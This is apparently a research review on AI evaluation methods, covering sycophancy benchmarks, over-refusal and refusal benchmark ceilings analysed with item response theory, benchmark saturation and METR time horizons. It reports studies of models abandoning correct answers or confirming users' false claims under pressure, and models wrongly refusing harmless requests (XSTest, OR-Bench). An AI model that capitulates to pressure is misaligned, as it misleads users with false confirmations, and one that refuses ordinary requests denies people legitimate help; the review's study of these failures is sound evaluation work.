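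Models adopted the user's claim 6.4% of the time on puzzles where one clue refutes it, and 48.0% of the time where refuting it takes 12 or 16 clues. Every model gave in more often on the deep questions (12 or 16 clues) than on the matched shallow ones (one clue), by between 7.3 and 43.1 percentage points. The table shows adoption rates with reasoning off.

| Model | Facts | Shallow puzzles | Deep puzzles |
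|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 1.0% | 20.0% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.1% | 12.2% | 55.3% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 3.6% | 9.7% | 35.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.9% | 1.3% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.7% | 5.1% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4% | 0.0% | 12.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.0% | 3.2% | 10.5% |

The models are within 3.6 points of one another on facts but spread over 47 points on deep puzzles. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5 look almost identical on facts, and both still resist most of the time at four clues. At eight clues, GLM-5.2 adopts the wrong answer in 66.7% of conversations, while Qwen3.5 stays near zero. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rises similarly, from 5.3% at four clues to 63.2% at eight. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5 rise only at twelve clues, to 29.7% and 31.8%. An evaluator comparing GLM-5.2 with Qwen3.5 would therefore learn most from the eight-clue questions.

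The compression of percentages near the ends of the scale doesn't seem to explain the whole pattern. In logits, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5 are about 0.3 apart on facts and 2.2 apart on deep puzzles. If both sets measured one trait with the same discrimination, the gaps should be about equal. The figure for facts is rough because it rests on about 14 adoptions in total, but the difference suggests the puzzles also measure something else.

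Firmness on facts also did not predict firmness on questions without a checkable answer. Gemini 3 Flash almost never gave up a fact, but in 35.6% of conversations it accepted the user's invented figure for an unknown quantity, such as the exact number of stars in a distant galaxy. Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted such a figure. On contested political questions, the rate at which models adopted the user's view ranged from 0.4% for Grok 4.3 to 51.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Yang and colleagues attribute these differences to guardrails, which are rules learned in training, such as not to assert made-up figures or take sides in politics.

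### Hard to solve and easy to check

Puzzles also get larger as the clue count rises. The four-clue questions come from puzzles with three houses and five or six clues, and the 16-clue questions come from puzzles with seven houses and more than thirty clues. Comparing questions within a pair removes the effect of puzzle size, but the deep question is still harder both to answer and to check.

The study's 26 systems of linear equations help to separate the difficulty of solving a problem from the difficulty of checking an answer. Solving eight equations with eight unknowns is laborious, but checking a proposed solution takes only one substitution, because the false solutions that models were pressed to accept fail almost every equation. The adoption rate across the eight models was about 6%, close to the rate for shallow puzzles. It should have been much higher if the difficulty of solving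 were decisive. GPT-5.6 Luna solved none of the systems with its reasoning off, yet it ended up endorsing the false solution in only 1.2% of conversations.

This supports the emphasis on checking, though less firmly than the 1.2% suggests. GPT-5.6 Luna endorsed the false solution at some point in 27.6% of the conversations but usually dropped it by the end. The main measure still counts a model as passing if it endorses a false solution and later withdraws the endorsement. On deep puzzles, GPT-5.6 Luna had the second-lowest adoption rate of the eight models when only the final reply counts (12.5%), but the second-highest when a concession at any turn counts (59.8%). Across the eight models, only 23% of withdrawals on questions with a correct answer ended with that answer. The rest ended with a different answer or none.

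### Abandoning an answer and deferring to the user

Yang and colleagues call it a *flip* when a model accepts a user's wrong answer to a puzzle it can solve. A model that can't solve the puzzle may accept the same answer because the user sounds sure and it has no better one, which they call *deference*. An ordinary sycophancy score adds the two together.

To separate them, the researchers used the model's first answers, which always come before any pressure. Each question appears in all 13 pressure conditions, so for a given conversation they looked at the model's first answers to the same question in the other twelve. They classed the question as one the model can solve if at least 80% of those answers were correct, and as one it can't solve if at most 20% were. They left out everything in between. They excluded the conversation's own first answer so that the reply under study would not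 help decide its own category. For two models, they also asked each reasoning question five times in isolation, and the results never contradicted the classification.

On deep puzzles, the models conceded in 3.5% of conversations about questions they could solve (11 of 310) and in 35.5% of conversations about questions they couldn't (114 of 321). More than nine in ten of the classified concessions were therefore deference on questions the models couldn't solve. Claude Sonnet 5 flipped in 1 of 80 conversations about questions it could solve and deferred in 13 of 24 about questions it couldn't. Much of the increase in concessions from shallow to deep puzzles reflects models being unable to solve the puzzles, and only a little reflects them abandoning an answer they could reach.

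*SPINE* uses a simpler rule to exclude ignorance, checking only whether the model's first answer was correct. The deep puzzles show how much ignorance this rule misses.

| First answer in the conversation | Model usually solves the question | Model usually can't |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9 of 301 conceded (3.0%) | 27 of 70 conceded (38.6%) |
| Wrong | 2 of 9 conceded (22.2%) | 87 of 251 conceded (34.7%) |

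Models gave up a lucky correct answer about as often as they adopted the user's answer after starting with a wrong one. Under the simpler rule, the concession rate would be 36 out of 371 (9.7%), with three-quarters of those concessions on questions the model usually gets wrong. MiniMax-M3 and GLM-5.2 made 17 of the 27 lucky-answer concessions, so the size of the distortion depends on which models are tested.

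The deep puzzles moved scores off the ceiling mainly by including questions that models couldn't answer, which is a problem for an evaluator who wants to measure firmness. On the questions models could answer, the pass rate was 96.5%, again near the ceiling. The 44-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5 may therefore reflect skill at puzzles more than willingness to contradict a user. Deference still harms the user by confirming a false answer. A model that defers needs to solve the problem or admit that it can't, whereas one that flips needs to keep the answer it has already worked out.

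The solvable questions in this comparison were probably also the ones with the fewest clues to combine, so models may have held firm on them partly because the user's claim was easier to refute. Varying a model's ability on the same questions is a better test.

### The same puzzles at maximum reasoning

With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5's first-turn solve rate on the deep puzzles rose from 69.9% to 100%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 24.4% to 98.1%. Adoption on these puzzles fell to zero, from 19.2% for Sonnet 5 and 12.5% for Luna. Across all the reasoning problems, including the equations, neither model endorsed a pushed answer at the end of any counted conversation (548 for Sonnet 5 and 648 for Luna).

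The fall for Claude Sonnet 5 looks larger than it was. At maximum reasoning, some of its replies on 14 questions, mostly the largest puzzles and systems, exceeded the limit of 64,000 tokens (word fragments), and Yang and colleagues treated them as missing. When only conversations with usable results in both settings are counted, its adoption fell by 7.8 points, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 16.7. GPT-5.6 Luna's adoption fell by 12.5 points with or without this restriction. The zeros also come from at most 50 different questions, though from many more conversations. By the rule of three, the failure rate on new questions of the same kind could still be about 6%.

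A probe's difficulty therefore depends on the model configuration. A deep puzzle that is informative about GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning off is as easy as a textbook probe for the same model with reasoning on. Suppose a developer selects puzzles by testing the model with reasoning off, then uses them to compare two system prompts at maximum reasoning. Both prompts would probably score 100%, and the developer could wrongly conclude that they prevent sycophancy equally well.

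Reasoning had less effect on personal-choice questions, such as whether to wind down with a warm bath or a slow walk, which have no correct answer to work out. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's preference 25.2% of the time, down from 44.2%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rate hardly changed (91.0% without reasoning and 89.6% with it). These scores can still rise or fall, but endorsing a warm bath is not dishonest, so they are a poor substitute for a test of truthfulness. The comparison also covers only two models.

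### When a high score before pressure collapses

In other studies, models that did well at first changed their answers under challenge far more often, so the low flip rate may not mean that pressure is harmless once a model knows the answer.

*CausalT5k* reports how often each model abandoned correct answers and how often it corrected wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose accuracy fell from 96.7% to 27.3%, abandoned 75.2% of its correct answers, compared with 37.9% for GPT-4 Turbo and 12.7% for GPT-5.2. GPT-3.5 rose from the lowest accuracy of the five models, 61.8%, to the highest, 87.2%, because it gave up about a fifth of its correct answers but changed all of its wrong ones. Each question has only two possible labels, so changing a wrong answer always makes it right, and the rise doesn't show that GPT-3.5 reasoned better the second time.

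Lucky guesses can't explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's drop in accuracy under pressure. A model that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's ten or so wrong answers imply about ten lucky guesses, but it abandoned about 221 correct answers. A habit of rejecting claims is harder to rule out. On a separate set of questions in the same benchmark, the model rejected every invalid causal claim but also 40% of the valid ones. If most claims in the pressure test were invalid, this habit would have raised its initial score even if it understood little about each case.

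Even a mild challenge can reveal a large difference between models with similar initial scores. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), the user asked only "Are you sure?" One model fell from 133 correct answers to 67, while another went from 131 to 132.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that after pushback, a small Qwen model and a small Llama model switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases, respectively. When they started out wrong, the same pushback was followed by a right answer in only 12.5% and 14.0% of cases. This suggests that pushback doesn't simply make the models look at the problem again, since that should also help them when they are wrong.

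### Certainty without firmness

A correct first answer is weak evidence that a model is sure of it. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured certainty directly by repeating questions before applying any pressure. They used multiple-choice questions on medical diagnosis, medical treatment, economics and business, and sampled each answer 100 times from six open models and 50 times from GPT-5.4. From the share p of samples that chose each option, they calculated the entropy

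H = −Σ p log₂ p

H is 0 if every sample gives the same answer and 2 bits if the samples are spread evenly over four options. The researchers then gave the model four options, let it choose, suggested a fifth option that was always wrong, and recorded how often it switched.

| Subject | Switch rate when certain (H = 0) | Switch rate when uncertain (H > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
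| Treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

These are averages over the seven models. Llama 3.3 70B showed the steepest rise, from 7.0% to 77.2% in economics. Olmo 3.1 32B hardly changed in business, where it switched in 4.9% of cases when certain and 4.6% when uncertain. Uncertainty makes most models more likely to switch, which agrees with the findings on deference. But these models also switched in 10% to 29% of cases when their answers had been perfectly consistent, and Guo and colleagues call these switches pure sycophancy.

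That label may be too strong. A model can give the same wrong answer 100 times, and the study counts a switch whether or not the first choice was correct. The model also hadn't seen the fifth option when it made its first choice, so it might switch because it would have preferred that option all along. Even when certain, models switched more often if the suggestion was the wrong answer they had been most inclined to choose. The researchers interpret this as an effect of plausibility on sycophancy, but models that honestly changed their minds would show the same pattern.

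When a model is rarely uncertain, the questions it is uncertain about can contribute less to its total switches than their switch rate suggests. The figures for Llama 3.3 70B imply that it was uncertain about only 4% of the economics questions. Those questions produced about a third of its switches, and questions on which it was certain produced the rest. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar pattern in about 760,000 trials with eleven frontier models, with each trial compared to the same conversation without the challenge. The effect of the challenge was several times larger near a model's boundary, but questions on which the model was certain still contributed about half of the total effect in the most affected cases. Testing only near-boundary questions would miss that half.

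The text of a first answer can also help predict whether a model will change it when challenged. In *Who Flips?* (2026), models that later changed their answers had tended to hedge more and write longer first answers. This is a correlation, but a researcher can measure hedging and length without sampling a question 100 times.

### Losing a fact and finding it again

*Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) contrasts most sharply with the 1.3%. The researchers gave 1,500 factual questions to eight small models, with roughly one to nine billion parameters, running in compressed form on local hardware. A question counted for a model only if the model answered it correctly in two different wordings. The user then contradicted the model, asserted a particular wrong answer, insisted on it, and finally appealed to authority. The models explicitly adopted the wrong answer, which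 the researchers call collapse, on 51.7% to 95.9% of the questions they had initially answered correctly.

The scoring rule can't account for the difference. Dutta and colleagues counted an adoption at any turn, but even by that measure no model in the study by Yang and colleagues exceeded 4.9% on facts. Model size probably matters more. On 78 questions that three sizes of Qwen 3.5 all passed, the largest model's collapse rate was 44.9 points lower than the smallest's. The questions were also harder for these models, and none passed the two-wording check on more than 21% of them. A small model can therefore score close to the floor on a fact that is a textbook probe for a frontier model, even if the small model knows the fact.

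Dutta and colleagues also tested whether models still knew the facts after each collapse by asking the question again, either in the same conversation or in a new one. Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly in 24 of 300 cases in the same conversation and 267 of 300 in a new one. A DeepSeek model with a similar collapse rate answered correctly in all 62 cases in the same conversation. Models with similar collapse scores can therefore differ in whether they recover when asked again or usually need a new conversation.

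The wording of the final question differed between the old and new conversations, which may have exaggerated the gap for Llama. In a corrected rerun with identical wording, Llama answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases with the full history, and in 42 when the history contained only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The rerun found no reliable difference for the Qwen and DeepSeek models. Models that failed to answer correctly after a collapse did not always still endorse the false claim. In an earlier experiment with 126 collapses, keeping the full history led to 68 correct answers, 20 repetitions of the false claim, 36 hedges or abstentions and two other answers.

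If a fresh conversation restores the fact, a developer might build that step into the system. Dutta and colleagues tried this with two models. Whenever an answer changed, the system asked the model the original question in one fresh context and a paraphrase in another. If the two replies agreed, the system gave that answer, and otherwise it abstained. Persistent false answers fell from 2 in 200 to none, which would count as an improvement on a test that rewards only holding a position. But in a separate set of conversations where the user was right to correct the model, correct final answers fell from 163 in 200 to none, because the fresh contexts also left out the user's evidence.

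### How much the wording of the pressure matters

Yang and colleagues found that rhetoric made little difference. Across all question types, plain repetition led to adoption in 15.0% of conversations, compared with 12.9% for fallacies and 13.2% for emotional appeals. They also fitted a logistic model to the outcomes, which scored 0.523 on a measure of fit, and removed one factor at a time. The score fell by 0.485 without question type, by 0.139 without the identity of the AI model, and by 0.009 without the pressure tactic. The drop for question type reflects more than how hard claims are to check, because the types include personal choices, on which adoption was 77.0%.

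Other studies found that wording had large effects. Dutta and colleagues compared twelve independently written challenges with their standard one and found that collapse was on average 13.2 to 29.0 points lower with the new challenges, depending on the model. For one model, collapse under individual challenges ranged from 22.2 points below the standard to 8.3 above it. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found that the form of pressure mattered more than its strength. An appeal to authority worked better than social pressure in a single message, but social pressure worked better when the user kept pushing. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, bare doubt moved the Qwen model more than an emotional appeal did, while the emotional appeal moved the Llama model more.

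Differences in study design explain at least part of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues kept the user's core lines the same in all 13 conditions, so they measured what rhetoric adds to a direct claim, and 84.0% of the final adoptions had already appeared after the first push. They did not compare a direct claim with a different kind of challenge. Huang and Zhang compared challenges that assert the opposite answer with challenges that only express doubt, and found that the rankings of the eleven models under the two were almost unrelated. A model that keeps answering Paris when a user insists on Lyon may therefore still change its answer when the user asks whether it is sure.

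## Which refusal benchmarks have hit the ceiling

Evaluators can judge a logic puzzle's difficulty in advance by counting the clues that refute the user, but they have to infer the difficulty of a harmful request afterwards, from which models refused and which complied. Two 2026 studies do this for widely used safety benchmarks by fitting response curves from item response theory.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) analysed six benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models on each. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed eight benchmarks with 5,255 probes and 192 models.

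### From responses to difficulties

Both studies start from a table with one row per model and one column per probe, where 1 marks a pass and 0 a failure. The average of a row is the model's pass rate, and the average of a column is the share of models that passed the probe. Software then estimates an ability for each model, and a difficulty and a discrimination for each probe, that together make the observed ones and zeros likely.

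Spagliardi and colleagues took the results for four benchmarks from HELM Safety, a public collection of safety test results. They scored a response 1 if the grader had put it in the highest safety category and 0 otherwise. This loses some detail, because a slightly careless answer and a dangerous one both score 0. They ran the other two benchmarks themselves, which cost about $100 for 29 models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response from each model to each probe and used each benchmark's own grading method. These methods range from searching for set phrases to asking another language model.

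On a benchmark of harmful requests, a request is highly difficult if even fairly cautious models tend to comply with it, regardless of how much harm it could do. A request for bomb-making instructions can be very easy to refuse, while a vaguer and less dangerous one can be difficult. On OR-Bench-Hard, a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, the difficult requests are the ones that many models wrongly decline.

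A probe's fitted difficulty also depends on which models were tested, and Spagliardi and colleagues warn against treating it as a fixed property of the probe. The grader can affect it too. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that both studies used, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues got a better fit when they allowed probes a minimum pass rate that even the least cautious models would reach. They suggest the grader may be lenient on some probes.

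### Where the scores bunch together

Spagliardi and colleagues found a clear ceiling on some benchmarks and none on others.

| Benchmark | Probes | Models | Models above 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 77 | 67 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 77 | 19 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 77 | Some (no count given) |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 82 | 0 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 29 | 0 |
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 29 | 0 |

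Anthropic Red Team has the strongest ceiling effect of the six benchmarks, with 87% of models scoring above 95%. It consists of conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers, and Anthropic published it in 2022, before the other five benchmarks existed. On HarmBench, about a quarter of the models score above 95%.

At a pass rate of 95%, a benchmark can still easily detect a model getting worse. Suppose all 1,000 probes in Anthropic Red Team were alike, with a discrimination of 1, and fine-tuning lowered a model's ability by one unit. A model that started at 95.7% would go from 43 failures to about 109, which is easy to detect, but one that started at 99.9% would go from one failure to about three, which could easily be chance. The benchmark can therefore detect a loss of caution in some of the 67 models but not in the best ones.

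The zeros in the last three rows also don't show that the questions are hard. WMDP-Bio asks four-option multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon, and a model passes by *not* choosing the correct answer. A model that knew no biology and guessed at random would score about 75%. However hard the questions are, a model could get above 95% only by avoiding the correct answers on purpose, or by refusing to answer if the scoring counts that as safe.

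SafetyBench is also multiple-choice, so it tests whether a model picks the safe option from a list, not whether it refuses a harmful request. AIR-Bench 2024, whose open-ended requests cover 314 categories of risk, is therefore the best remaining evidence that models can still score below the ceiling on a refusal benchmark. Its strict scoring rule may account for part of that gap, because it counts a partly safe response as a failure.

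### Probes that still separate models

Only a few probes gave the same result for every model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 of their 5,255 probes (3.6%) because they had no usable responses left or because every model had the same result. Among the 134 models with complete data, results still differed between models on 5,055 probes.

That is a low bar, however, because a probe stays in the set if just one of the 192 models differs from the rest. The models ranged from about one billion to about a trillion parameters and included old ones such as GPT-3.5, but not the largest 2026 models from OpenAI or Anthropic. A developer comparing two versions of a frontier model would probably see different results on far fewer probes. The study doesn't report how many models scored near 100% on each benchmark, so it can't confirm the ceilings that Spagliardi and colleagues found.

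Probes that do vary are not equally useful. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark. Spagliardi and colleagues measured the spread as the standard deviation of the discriminations divided by their mean, which ranged from 0.46 for SimpleSafetyTests to 0.97 for WMDP-Bio.

The most information a probe can give is a²/4, where a is its discrimination, so doubling the discrimination quadruples that maximum. If discriminations follow a log-normal distribution, as both studies assumed before fitting, the top tenth of probes would hold about 34% of the maximum information in SimpleSafetyTests and about 64% in WMDP-Bio. On AIR-Bench 2024, six well-chosen probes per model ranked ten new models in nearly the same order as all 5,694 did.

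The three benchmarks on which no model scores above 95% have not hit the ceiling, but they have the most uneven discrimination, with ratios of 0.92 or more. Most of their probes do little to distinguish between models.

Some of the apparent differences between probes are noise. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, fitted each half separately, and checked whether the 25 most discriminating probes in the first half discriminated as well in the second. These probes kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. The figures rose to 68% and 76% when the researchers added assumptions that limit extreme values. An evaluator who picks the best probes from a small group of models will therefore tend to overrate them.

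### What fitted ability adds near 100%

Spagliardi and colleagues argue that fitted abilities can separate models whose raw pass rates are at the ceiling. The 67 models with pass rates above 95% on Anthropic Red Team have fitted abilities from 1.19 to 6.06. In their example, models with pass rates of 95.7% and 99.9% look similarly safe but can be almost five units of ability apart.

The raw results already separate those two models, because one failed 43 of the 1,000 probes and the other failed one. The difference of 4.2 percentage points is more than six times its standard error. Converting the two pass rates to logits gives 3.10 and 6.91, so most of the gap appears without fitting any curves to the probes. Fitting also hardly changes the order of the models, since the rank correlation between ability and pass rate was at least 0.97 on every benchmark. Fitted ability is still useful because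 it corrects the compression of percentages near 100%.

The estimates also become less certain towards the top, where they depend on very few failures. To keep the estimates finite, both studies assume, before looking at the responses, that abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This assumption, called a *prior*, pulls every estimate towards 0.

The table shows the effect on an invented benchmark of 1,000 identical probes with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.

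| Failures | Ability without a prior | Standard error without a prior | Ability with a prior of SD 1 | Ability with a prior of SD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 3.10 | 0.16 | 3.03 | 3.08 |
| 1 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 5.09 | 5.99 |
| 0 | Infinite | Undefined | 5.25 | 6.43 |

The standard error is about six times as large for the model with one failure as for the model with 43. Doubling the standard deviation of the prior hardly changes the estimate for the model with 43 failures, but it raises the estimate for a perfect score by about 1.2 units, even though the model's responses are the same. The estimate for a perfect score therefore depends largely on the researchers' choice of prior and the number of probes.

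The equation that Spagliardi and colleagues use shows how strong the pull is. With their prior, the estimate settles where

θ = Σ aⱼ(xⱼ − Pⱼ)

Here xⱼ is 1 if the model passed probe j and 0 if it failed, and Pⱼ is the fitted curve's probability of passing. When every discrimination is 1, the right-hand side is the number of failures the curves predict minus the actual number. An ability of 6.06 would then mean that the curves predict about six more failures than the model had. An excess of a few failures matters little for a model with 43 failures but a great deal for a model with one.

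The prior also fits these models poorly. Under a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about 12% of models would have an ability above 1.19, but about 87% did on Anthropic Red Team. Spagliardi and colleagues give a formula for the standard error of each ability but do not report its values for the top models, so a reader can't tell which of the 67 reliably differ.

A paired test on the raw failures gives a rough answer. A model has to fail at least six probes to differ significantly from one with a perfect score at the 5% level (five failures give p = 0.063, and six give p = 0.031). Six failures correspond to a pass rate of 99.4% on Anthropic Red Team, 98.5% on HarmBench and 94% on SimpleSafetyTests. A model that scores 95% or more on SimpleSafetyTests therefore cannot be distinguished from a perfect one, whatever ability the software assigns to it.

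Even a difference of six failures may not reappear in a second run. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from the same hosted models again, a median of 2.8% of results changed on Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark of requests that a model should decline. The median was 25% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, because its automatic grader is sensitive to small changes in wording. The researchers had selected these probes in advance, and an average probe may be steadier, but the gap between one failure and seven in 1,000 is only 0.6 percentage points.

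Fitted abilities have some advantages over pass rates. They put models that answered different subsets of a benchmark on a common scale. They can also separate two models with the same number of failures, because failing a more discriminating probe lowers the estimate more. Under the two-parameter model, the difficulty of the failed probes doesn't affect this comparison if both models answered the same probes. Evaluators can also use the fitted curves to see which range of ability has too few probes.

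None of this can show how a model with no failures would respond to harder requests. A reader who infers from an ability of 6 that the model would also resist more subtle requests is extrapolating beyond the data and assuming that those requests measure the same trait. That assumption needs checking, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that their eight benchmarks measure at least two different abilities.

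Transcripts can still reveal differences in capability after scores saturate, but in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* much of the evidence for those differences came from the models' reasoning and tool use. The prediction error for cybersecurity rose from 0.20 to 0.75 when the researchers hid the reasoning, and to 0.79 when they hid the tool use. The study covered science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity but not refusals. A two-sentence refusal contains no tool use and gives a judge much less to compare.

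### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

The broader study by Akhtar and colleagues, published in February 2026, found that 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The figure depends on how the researchers measured saturation. They took the scores of the top five models, s₁ to s₅, and calculated

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

where SE is the standard error of the difference between the first and fifth scores. The index S is close to 1 when the five models are close together compared with the noise, and the researchers classed values of 0.7 or more as high.

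The definition requires the top models to be both indistinguishable and close to the ceiling, but the index measures only whether they are indistinguishable. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the leading model is always at the ceiling. One of the 29 benchmarks, LiveBench, which has regularly updated questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. The researchers describe this as stagnation.

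The index also depends on how the researchers treat the size of a benchmark. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they calculated the standard error as if a benchmark with n questions had only √n. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%. Counting the 500 questions as about 22 gives a standard error of 3.4 percentage points and an index of 0.92, which puts the benchmark in the highest of the study's five saturation bands. Counting all 500 gives a standard error of 0.7 points and an index of about 0.14, which puts it in the second lowest band, even though a conventional statistical test would still not separate first place from fifth. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every question in all 60 benchmarks, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although their order changed little. The study's ranking of benchmarks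 is therefore more dependable than its count of saturated ones.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in an analysis that considered several factors together. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated. This is partly a result of the saturation index formula, because a larger test has a smaller standard error and so a lower index for the same scores. But larger benchmarks also distinguish close scores better. Anthropic Red Team can distinguish a perfect score from 99.4%, while the smaller SimpleSafetyTests can distinguish it only from 94%.

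Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and private questions, and they advise against relying on secrecy to prevent it. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Even when keeping questions private stops developers from training on them, models can still get better at the task. Benchmarks written by experts seemed less saturated than others of the same age. Open-ended questions lasted no longer than multiple-choice ones.

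*Lost in Benchmarks* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many capability benchmarks lack questions hard enough for the best models. It fitted response curves to 12 models' answers to 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. The difficulty of the hardest questions rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models had abilities well above 3.0. With a discrimination of 1, a model whose ability is two units above a question's difficulty would answer it correctly 88% of the time.

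That comparison probably overstates the problem, because the researchers also gave each question a maximum pass rate, even for the best models. If strong models keep failing a question, the software can lower that maximum instead of raising the question's estimated difficulty. The paper lists GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA, two sets of science questions, among the benchmarks that still challenge many models. The estimates also come from only 12 models, which is few for fitting four properties of each question.

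A benchmark can be saturated for one model and still work well for another. *SimGuide* (2026), a study of how AI agents plan around a user's preferences, made five comparisons between ways of giving the agent information about the user. The differences were significant in all five comparisons with Llama 3.3 70B, in three with GPT-4o and in two with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparisons that showed no significant difference with Claude were between conditions in which most tasks had a perfect score. *SimGuide* recommends reporting the number of perfect scores alongside the average, which would help readers notice a ceiling.

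### When a model completes the longest tasks

METR met the same problem when measuring what AI agents can do on their own. Its main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's tasks ranged from questions that take a person a few seconds to programming problems that take many hours, and METR hired programmers to find out how long people needed. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve to the chance of success at each task length, using length in place of a fitted difficulty, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

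To locate that crossing, METR needs both tasks the agent usually fails and tasks it usually completes. If an agent completes nearly everything, the crossing lies beyond the longest tasks, and its estimated position depends on the assumed shape of the curve. METR therefore warned in 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

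The estimates also became more sensitive to choices in the analysis, much as estimates of ability near a perfect score depend on the prior. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. There were fewer failures from which to locate the recent models' curves, so the penalty had more influence on them.

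If an agent reaches the top of the range of METR's tasks, the results can support the claim that its time horizon is at least about 16 hours, but they can't show that it is below 40 or 100 hours. This matters most when a developer's safety argument depends on a model being unable to do long tasks. Anthropic's inconclusive influence-campaign test had the same limitation.

METR has since added harder tasks, and the 16-hour warning applies to the earlier set. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the new set includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities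 "are getting harder to measure".

One of the open-ended tasks asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. If the only score is useful or not useful, every model is at the floor, so the scores can't yet show which model came closest to a useful result.

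## Finding where behaviour changes

METR can locate an agent's time horizon only if its tasks include some that the agent usually fails. Similarly, an evaluator who wants to find where a model starts refusing needs requests on both sides of that point, preferably several close to it. Guesses about which requests those are can be badly wrong, so the evaluator has to write candidates, send each to the model repeatedly and count the refusals.

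### What makes a request hard to judge

Five properties can bring a request close to the boundary:

- Severity of the harm. Many people would help a friend invent an excuse for missing a party, but few would do so for a court hearing. The hard cases lie in between.
- Ambiguity of intent. A shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A thief could ask the same question and tell the same story.
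- Alarming words in a harmless request. A programmer asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program.
- Missing context. Someone asks how to open a suitcase without its code and doesn't say whose suitcase it is. One more fact would settle the matter.
- Overlap between legitimate and harmful uses. A list of the most common passwords helps people avoid them and helps attackers guess them, so knowing that this user is honest doesn't remove the risk of publishing it.

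A prompt feature that makes one model fail can have no effect on another. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, in ten types of 25. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that put an alarming phrase in an explicitly safe setting, such as building a weapon in Minecraft, but only three of the privacy questions about public figures and institutions. GPT-4 fully refused none of the safe-setting questions but 13 of the 25 about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. Removing Llama 2's system prompt lowered its full refusals across all 250 questions from 38% to 14%. The test could register this change because the model's initial refusal rate was well away from both 0% and 100%.

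Alarming words seem to make the decision easier when a request really is harmful. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and collected 20 responses to each. Responses tended to be more consistent when the request contained words such as "bomb" or "hack" (r = 0.18) and less consistent when it was several sentences long (r = −0.21). Both correlations are weak and come from an exploratory analysis.

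Subject matter made a larger difference. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses received the same label (refusal, partial answer or full answer). Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Whether reproducing a text is lawful can depend on facts that the request leaves out, which may be why the models' responses varied.

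### Ladders and matched pairs

An evaluator can find where a property of a request changes a model's behaviour by building a ladder, a series of requests in which only that property increases, step by step. To test severity, the request might be "Write a two-sentence message with a made-up excuse for missing ___", with the blank filled by a party, a dentist's appointment, a day at work, a university exam, jury service or a court hearing. The evaluator sends each version 20 times, each time in a new conversation.

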